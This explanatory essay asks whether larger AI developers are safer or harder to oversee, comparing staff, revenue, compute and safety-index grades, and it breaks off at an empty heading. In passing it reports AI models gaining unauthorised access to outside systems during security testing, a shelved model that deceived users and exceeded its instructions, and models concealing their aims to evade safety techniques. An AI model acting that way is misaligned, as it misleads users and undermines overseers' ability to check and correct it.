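# Are larger AI developers safer, or only harder to oversee?

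## What "larger", "safer" and "harder to oversee" mean

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models or substantially retrains models that others have built. The few that make the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers, and some have grown within a few years from start-ups into companies with thousands of staff and tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. One common view is that larger developers build safer systems because they can pay for more testing, tighter security and more safety researchers. Another is that size mainly hides problems, because managers lose track of what their own teams and models do, and regulators, auditors and the public find it even harder to find out or to force a change.

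A developer can take more care than any of its rivals and still be harder to check, much as a large hospital may have better surgeons than a village clinic but also more places for a mistake to go unnoticed. Evidence that a developer is careful therefore doesn't refute the worry about oversight, nor does its secrecy show that its systems are dangerous. Much of the disagreement also arises because "larger" and "safer" each have several meanings, and a developer can rank high in one sense and low in another.

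### Measures of size

A developer's size can mean its safety staff, total staff, revenue, computing power, users or the breadth of its parent company. The choice of measure matters even when comparing only three developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

The number of safety staff bears most directly on the question, but it is also the hardest figure to establish. Olson (2026) roughly estimated it in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI (now SpaceXAI). There is no agreed definition of safety staff, so an engineer who trains a model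 to refuse dangerous requests could be counted as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. The distinction has since become less clear at OpenAI, which merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

Google DeepMind was the largest AI developer by total staff, at least in 2025. *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to thousands of employees but were still well behind it. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These comparisons are rough because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and other support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside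 DeepMind, as may some Google employees who work on AI. Leaving out either group would make Google's AI effort look smaller than it is.

Anthropic is larger than OpenAI by revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is consistent with the $10 billion of third-quarter revenue in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Run rates favour the fastest-growing companies, though. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which is about half of the $65 billion run rate when doubled to cover a full year. Google DeepMind has no comparable figure because Google earns money from its models through search, advertising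 and cloud services.

The order changes again when developers are ranked by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses each developer's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have led.

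OpenAI is larger by user count, with products that reach around one billion people. User counts are a weaker measure of Anthropic's size. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers worth at least $1 million a year each. These customers may provide Claude to their whole workforce or to their own customers, who might not be counted as Anthropic's users.

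Google is far ahead on corporate breadth, but a company with many businesses doesn't necessarily have a large AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. Much of Google's share doesn't go to DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Anthropic rents most of its capacity from cloud companies, including Google.

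The measures of size also matter for different reasons. Revenue and safety staff affect whether a developer can afford to be careful. Total staff and corporate breadth affect whether anyone can follow what happens inside it, and the number of users affects how far a failure spreads. A developer can have enough users for a failure to cause widespread harm but too little revenue or too few safety staff to prevent it.

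Any label of "large" or "small" also needs a date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A study that classed Anthropic as small three years ago may have been right then, but would mislead a reader who applied its findings to the company now.

### Model size and market concentration

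Developer size is different from model size, which is the number of parameters in a model, the numerical values that training adjusts. A large developer can sell small, cheap models beside its biggest ones. A start-up with a dozen staff can retrain a very large open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify. A developer's total computing power is also a poor guide to the size of its models. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to serving users, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

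Market concentration, the degree to which a few developers hold most of a market, is different from the size of those developers. If every developer doubled its revenue, each would be twice as large, but the market would be no more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives one indication of concentration: the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Concentration carries risks even where every developer is careful, since one fault in a widely used model reaches everyone who depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) lists "market concentration and single points of failure" among the systemic risks of AI. Whether developers would race less if there were fewer of them is also a question about concentration, and it can't be answered from the size of any one company.

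### Three meanings of "safer"

A developer can be safer in its practices, meaning that it tests models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft, monitors them for misuse and employs people with the authority to delay a release. Outsiders can judge much of this from published documents, and company safety grades rely heavily on it. But a developer with good practices may still miss the places where its systems fail. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety and reliability research of five leading companies with that of six universities, using 1,178 papers drawn from a set of 9,439 on generative AI. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before deployment, specifically testing and model alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend). A developer could lead in this work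 and still know little about how its products fail in a school or a clinic.

In a second sense, a developer is safer if its systems fail less often per use, which is what most people mean when they call an airline safe. Measuring this requires counts of both failures and uses, and public data on both are weak. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents by developer. Among incidents involving the ten most frequently named developers, it places OpenAI first with 14% and Meta second with 10%. These figures are not adjusted for use. OpenAI's number rose steeply in 2023, just after ChatGPT became available to the public, but one would expect a surge in users to cause such a rise even if the product had become no more dangerous. In almost half of all reported incidents, nobody has identified the developer.

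The third sense is less total harm, meaning everything that goes wrong because of a developer's systems, added up over all their uses. Anthropic's figures illustrate the difference between a rate and a total. Nolan reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of the first half's $16.3 billion would be between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. A developer a hundredth of the size with the same share would have taken about $10 million from such customers. The estimate covers only the violators Anthropic caught, so a developer that looked less hard would report a lower share and seem safer to an outsider.

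An invented example shows how much the second and third senses can differ. A small developer has 1 million users and one serious failure a year for every 100,000 of them. A large developer has 500 million users and one serious failure a year for every 10 million. The last row of the table shows the case where 500 small developers serve the large developer's users instead.

| Invented case | Users | Serious failures per user, per year | Serious failures per year |
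|---|---|---|---|
| One small developer | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| One large developer | 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 50 |
| 500 small developers | 500 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |

The large developer is 100 times safer per user than the small one but does five times as much total harm, because it has 500 times as many users. Total failures equal the number of users multiplied by the failure rate, so a developer with 500 times the users does less total harm only if its failure rate is more than 500 times lower.

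Which comparison matters depends on what the large developer's users would otherwise have done. If they would have used small developers' AI, the large developer's growth replaced 5,000 failures with 50 and prevented a great deal of harm. If most of them would not have used AI at all, the 50 failures are added harm, to be weighed against any benefit to those users.

The example also assumes that every failure is equally bad and that failures grow with the number of users. Some of the most serious risks don't grow that way. A thief who steals a dangerous model needs only one copy, whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Nolan also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. Such incidents can happen without any customers, so dividing them by the number of users would produce a meaningless figure.

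### Oversight from inside and outside

Internal oversight is a developer's own ability to detect, judge and stop risky conduct by its models and staff. A monitoring system may miss the conduct, a manager may misjudge it, or there may be nobody with the authority to halt a profitable product. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, which would make risky conduct harder to detect. Company structure affects who has the authority to stop it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. On most other matters that go to a shareholder vote, a company controlled by the seven co-founders will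 hold 50.1% of the votes.

External oversight is the ability of regulators, auditors, courts, investors and the public to learn and change what a developer does. Here too, outsiders can know what a developer is doing without being able to change it. The registration statement disclosed a good deal about Anthropic that the public had not known, but gave the public no say in what the company does next. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has more leverage. In October 2026 it demanded information on Anthropic's product safety and security, among other subjects.

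"Harder to oversee" should mean that the same effort, relative to the amount of activity, uncovers or corrects a smaller share of the problems. A developer that doubles in size has more to oversee, but if twice as many auditors catch the same share of problems as before, overseeing it has become more expensive without becoming harder in this sense.

Much of this oversight relies on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For example, it might commit the developer to restricting access to a model and tightening security once the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer can change the framework unless a law prevents it. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can compare the card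 with the framework to check whether the developer followed it, but they see only the tests the developer chose to describe.

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its safeguards. Some evaluators have little more access than a paying customer, while others work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a closer arrangement, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The evaluators can still examine only what OpenAI gives them access to.

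Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release or instead of it. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so they can use a powerful model internally for months while outsiders have no document about it and may not know it exists. Such use is growing quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

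### The premises each side needs

The case that larger developers are safer rests on these premises:

- Developers put some of the money that growth brings into safety work.
- That work reduces failures in actual use, as well as improving test results and published policies.
- For a claim about total harm, either the failure rate falls by a larger factor than use grows, or the users would otherwise have gone to less careful developers.

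The case that size mainly hides problems needs others:

- As a developer grows, the same relative effort reveals a smaller share of its problems to its managers, to outsiders or to both.
- People who do learn of a problem find it harder to make a large developer change course.
- Small developers do not escape scrutiny just as easily by other routes, such as publishing little and attracting no attention.
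- For the stronger claim that large developers are *only* harder to oversee, any better safety record they have comes from failures that nobody noticed, and not from failures that they prevented.

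## The argument that large developers can afford more safety work

The simplest reason to expect a large developer to be safer is that it can pay for more safety work. The argument depends on four claims:

- Much safety work costs about the same however large the developer is.
- Large developers have the money to pay for it.
- They spend that money on safety.
- The spending changes which models they release, or in what form.

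There is good public evidence on what safety work costs and how much money developers have, but much less on how much they spend on safety and how often that spending changes a release.

### Costs that don't grow with the number of users

Before releasing a powerful model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, covers several parts of this work, including how much effort a developer puts into drawing out a model's full ability, since a careless test can make a model look weaker than it is. It also covers human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Such a trial needs as many volunteers and specialists for a model that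 will have a thousand users as for one that will have a hundred million.

The cost of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model break its own rules, also depends mostly on the number of models. The cost of protecting a model from theft depends largely on how capable the thieves are, although a company with more staff and data centres has more to protect. The running cost of monitoring, however, grows with use. A developer designs the system once, but it must scan every conversation, and people must review the suspicious ones.

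Suppose that the tests, red-teaming, security and design of the monitoring system together cost $50 million a year. The true cost could be several times higher or lower than this assumed figure. Anthropic's growth shows how quickly such a cost can shrink as a share of revenue. The company took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further $16.956 billion in the third quarter alone, against $1.382 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

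| Developer | Revenue at a yearly rate | Share taken by a $50 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| Invented small developer | $200 million | 25% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | 0.07% |

Suppose the monitoring system costs every developer a further 1% of revenue. If F is the fixed cost, R is yearly revenue and v is the share of revenue spent on monitoring, safety work takes F/R + v of revenue. The small developer pays 26%, while Anthropic pays about 1.15% at its first-half rate. Doubling Anthropic's revenue would lower its share only to about 1.08%, because nearly all of its spending on safety work is the monitoring cost, which grows with use. Fixed costs therefore give a developer with $30 billion in revenue a large advantage over one with $200 million,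 but they are almost no reason to expect a developer with $60 billion to be safer than one with $30 billion.

Some small developers don't need a full safety programme of their own. One that sells a weak model has less to test for, and one with a stronger model may be able to hire an outside evaluator that has already built the tests. Small developers are at the greatest disadvantage when their models are nearly as capable as those of the largest companies, because the danger depends on a model's capabilities, whatever its developer earns.

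The fixed cost of safety work also rises as models improve. In early November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold that its safety framework sets for AI that greatly speeds up research. Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. A frontier developer usually has to pay for such measures first, before anyone has worked out how to do them cheaply.

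### The money available

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to examine because it is selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, out of $141 billion raised. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before expenses. A $50 million safety programme would cost less than 0.04% of the money Anthropic had in October.

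Mowshowitz explains that the company's reported net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, which seems to contradict this, came from an accounting revaluation. Anthropic's rising share price made some of its notes, a form of debt that converts into shares, more expensive on paper. The company's operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

Little of the money is spare, however. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. That is almost seven times what it had on hand in October. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.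 Such a company can easily pay for tests, but it will find it harder to delay a finished model because it must keep paying for computing in the meantime.

### What developers spend on safety

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, shows that a company can hire on a large scale and still neglect safety. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report, found that its AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. xAI, meanwhile, had hundreds of "AI tutors" labelling Grok's answers to improve them. The figure for the safety team comes from two unnamed sources, and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

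The company began recruiting more safety staff after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, still found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

Olson's estimate of safety staff at four developers also shows uneven hiring, with about 200 at OpenAI, more than at the other three combined. Some safety work, such as designing a test for help with biological weapons, needs a minimum number of specialists whatever the company's size. A hypothetical start-up with four of its 40 employees in safety would have a safety share of 10%, about three times the average in Olson's estimate, but four people couldn't cover biology, hacking, deception and theft in any depth.

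The share of staff who work on safety matters more for work that grows with the company. If a developer doubles the number of products it launches and keeps its safety team at 200, the team can still run the same tests on each new model, but each launch gets half as much of the team's time. A growing developer can add safety staff every year and still check each product less.

Headcount is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much safety work a developer does. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A small team with plenty of computing power may now do more than a large team without it. But Anthropic also warned that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine this work, so people still have to check it, and the number of people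 who can do so still limits how much safety work gets done.

AI developers spend most of their money on computing power. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). One per cent of that is $89 million, more than the assumed safety programme would cost in a full year. A small shift in how a developer divides its computing power could therefore matter more to safety than a large change in hiring. The total doesn't show how much computing went to safety research rather than to training new models or serving customers.

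OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

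Because OpenAI based the pledge on its capacity in 2023, the promised computing would have become a small share of the company's total even if delivered in full. If capacity had tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. OpenAI also gave no number of chips or hours, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the pledge.

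### When tests stop a release

A developer could fund its safety team generously and still release every model on schedule, whatever the team found. However, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what its users asked for without checking with them.

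The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI's size probably made the loss easier to bear. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only a week before, so it had other new products to sell. It also had the resources to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A start-up that had put all its money into one model might have gone bankrupt in the meantime, or released the model anyway.

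Larger developers can pay for tests more easily, but this doesn't make it easier for them to act on the results, because the cost of a delay grows with revenue. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If delaying a model for a month cost it 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose $57 million, more than the yearly cost of the programme in the earlier example. At the same rate, the small developer with $200 million in yearly revenue would lose about $170,000. Both would lose the same share of their revenue, so the larger one could bear the delay more easily only if it had other products or savings to cover the loss.

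GPT-6.1 Astra is one case, but OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders seldom learn that a company has dropped a model, and they are even less likely to learn that managers have overruled a worrying test result. So they can't tell how often safety tests change a release, or whether this happens more often at large developers than at small ones.

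Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely.

More spending can also provide less protection than it seems to. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Companies list many possible problems in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the admission doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. Nolan reports that Anthropic also gives a more specific warning in the filing. Its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and it expects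 that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. In that case, a developer would have to spend more each year just to keep its test results as reliable as they were.

### Safety work that customers pay for

OpenAI also had a business reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Few companies want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. Because much safety work overlaps with product quality, sceptics can object that if developers pay for safety because it sells, they will concentrate on failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. They will spend less on dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as the theft of a model or its use in making a weapon. A bigger budget might then add little protection for the public, even if it greatly improved the product.

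Anthropic replies that customer demand can make the whole industry more careful. A spokesperson quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful and can succeed commercially by doing so. The same work can also serve both commercial and safety purposes. For example, training an agent to follow its instructions at a bank should help it do the same when it works on the developer's own code.

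This reply is convincing where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. They can see whether an agent follows instructions, but not whether its developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the model. Customers also don't always prefer the more careful company. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December, while the scandal over its sexualised images was at its height. Publicity probably explains part of the rise, but the scandal evidently didn't drive users away. The pressure on xAI came largely from governments. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations.

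Large developers sometimes give up revenue to keep a limit that a customer dislikes. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's technology across the federal government. Anthropic's size helped here too, because it had many other customers. A start-up that depended on one government contract would have had to choose between keeping the limit and staying in business.

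Some critics believe growth creates danger faster than safety spending can reduce it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". One reason for such fears is how developers earn the money they spend on safety. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Under that plan, Anthropic pays for safety work with revenue that depends on building models that need more safety work.

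The most expensive safety measure is to pause building more powerful models. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. All four can afford the tests that would show when to pause. But a developer that paused could lose customers while its rivals kept going, and the largest developers have the most customers to lose.

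## What safety ratings show about companies of different sizes

If large developers use their money to work carefully, they should do well when outsiders grade them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes such grades twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek, the cloud business of the Chinese internet group Alibaba, and Mistral, the top European developer.

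The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models. They grouped the indicators into six domains and gave the evidence to seven outside experts in AI and its governance. Each expert graded companies in the domains closest to their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). A company's score in each domain is the average of those grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

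| Company | Parent's country | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
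| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The widest gap is in governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B there, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The companies also differ sharply on safety frameworks, which five of the nine have published.

No company did well in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest with a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs for this domain in the previous edition, so none of the companies had produced a convincing plan after another half-year of growth.

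The reviewers also found gaps that a shortage of money can't explain. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed, though several could pay for one with a day's revenue. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

### Weaker pledges from the leaders

The institute found that the four highest-scoring companies were also the four retreating from earlier promises to pause. Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own if its models came too close to a danger limit, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers saw a similar retreat at Meta.

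One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the findings suggest that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. Neither company has to do anything until all its main rivals agree, and neither has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

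Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework, a B-, because reviewers also credited its detailed risk tiers and the outside reviews of its risk reports. A company can therefore rank first while becoming less willing to stop. The grades also exclude events after early June, such as OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Do scores rise with size?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference *d* between each company's places on the two lists, square it, and add up the squares. For *n* companies, the correlation is:

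1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

With nine companies, the last part is 9 × 80 = 720.

The first comparison sets safety scores against the headcount of the whole parent company. Only the order of the headcounts matters, and the gaps between the largest companies are wide. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Alibaba each employ more than 100,000 people. Meta has tens of thousands of staff, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has more than 10,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands each. The order of those two is a rough estimate, as is the order of the three smallest companies.

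| Company | Place by score | Place by parent's headcount | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| xAI | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 78, so the rank correlation is 1 − 468/720 = 0.35. Reordering the companies whose ranks are uncertain keeps it between 0.30 and 0.45. On this measure, companies with larger parent companies tend to score slightly better.

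The second comparison ranks developers by their own AI revenue. Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second, according to the Financial Times' July figures, which AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays. Placing Google third is an assumption, because it doesn't report its revenue from AI models separately. The other six developers have no figures that allow a fair comparison.

Even so, the correlation must lie between 0.42 and 1. The top three companies are in the same order on both lists, so they add nothing to the sum of squared rank differences. The other six add 0 if their order by revenue matches their order by score and 70 if it is the exact reverse, which gives a minimum of 1 − 420/720 = 0.42. If the six were in random order, the correlation would average about 0.71. Moving Google to first place would lower the minimum to 0.37.

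Revenue is probably more closely correlated with safety scores than headcount is, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from three companies. They sell the most AI partly because their models are among the best. Better models also attract more outside testing and more pressure to publish results, so the correlation between revenue and scores may be due to model capability.

Nine companies are too few to establish whether size and safety scores are related. If headcount and safety scores were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.35 about a third of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Removing a single company can also change the result substantially. Without Anthropic, the headcount correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.48.

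Among the five American companies, the correlation between headcount and safety score falls to −0.6, because Anthropic and OpenAI have the fewest staff and the best scores. The weak positive correlation across all nine companies therefore depends on comparing companies in different countries. Five companies are even weaker evidence than nine, but the change in sign shows that the result for all nine could easily reflect something other than size.

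Another way to test the effect of size is to follow one company as it grows. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its safety score was 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition and 2.66 a year later. The institute changed some indicators in between, and reviewers may expect more from a company as its models become more powerful, so Anthropic could have improved without getting a higher score. Still, if higher revenue led to better safety practices, we would expect a larger change.

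### Four companies that don't fit

Anthropic is a tiny fraction of Alphabet's size but outscores Google DeepMind in five of the six domains and ties with it on risk assessment. Part of the difference is that Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both the instructions its products give to its models and a full description of how the models should behave. The reviewers also marked Google down for the wider company's political activity, which they contrasted with the public statements of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They could not tell who inside Google has the power to halt a release.

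A broad business can lower a company's grade. Meta's D- for current harms reflects both its chatbots and children's safety on its platforms, including a $375 million jury verdict. A company that only trains models can't lose marks for a social network. This wider range of possible harms is a disadvantage of size when judging the whole company, but the grade is weak evidence of how carefully Meta's researchers test a new model.

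Alibaba has one of the largest workforces of the nine parent companies, yet its cloud business came sixth. It failed risk assessment and has no published safety framework. It did better on current harms, where grades depend heavily on how models perform in safety tests. It got a C- there, ahead of Meta, and one reviewer found its results "stronger than expected". Its models seem to behave better than one would expect from its documents.

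xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Its score had been 1.23 in July 2025 and was 0.65 a year later. Blaming the takeover would be premature, though. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images began before it, and xAI's safety team had been tiny for most of the previous year. The institute also added an indicator for how companies handle serious incidents, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time. The timing does show that joining a much larger company had not repaired xAI's safety record within four months.

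### What the reviewers can see

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. The survey has 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also count toward others. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing arrangements that they had not fully published. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

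Writing policies and answering questionnaires takes staff, so this method should favour large companies. Yet Alibaba, which has ample staff, didn't complete the questionnaire, while the much smaller Z.ai did. Willingness seems to matter at least as much as resources. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer, in which case a completed questionnaire would be a sign of good practice as well as adding to a company's score.

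The reviewers mostly judge companies' practices. The "current harms" domain comes closest to measuring outcomes, but it relies on standard tests and publicly reported incidents, which the institute acknowledges probably understate the harm. The institute also can't check companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. A company that does careful work in private will score badly, and one that describes its work too favorably may score too well.

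The institute doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Google has defended enormous networks for decades and may be better at preventing theft than any start-up. If so, the index leaves out one of the most plausible safety benefits of being large.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effects of country and law. Chinese companies must file their algorithms with the authorities and pass security assessments before launching many services, so they have less reason than American companies to publish voluntary frameworks. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this, but that can't remove the problem, because none of the three Chinese companies has the kind of published framework that earns most of the marks in that domain. Stricter regulation doesn't guarantee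 a good grade, since Mistral came last and is subject to European AI law.

The institute's own views may also affect the results. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A careful company that disagrees with such a ban would get no credit for its reasons. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported the institute in its early years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but xAI has still received failing grades.

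### Transparency scores

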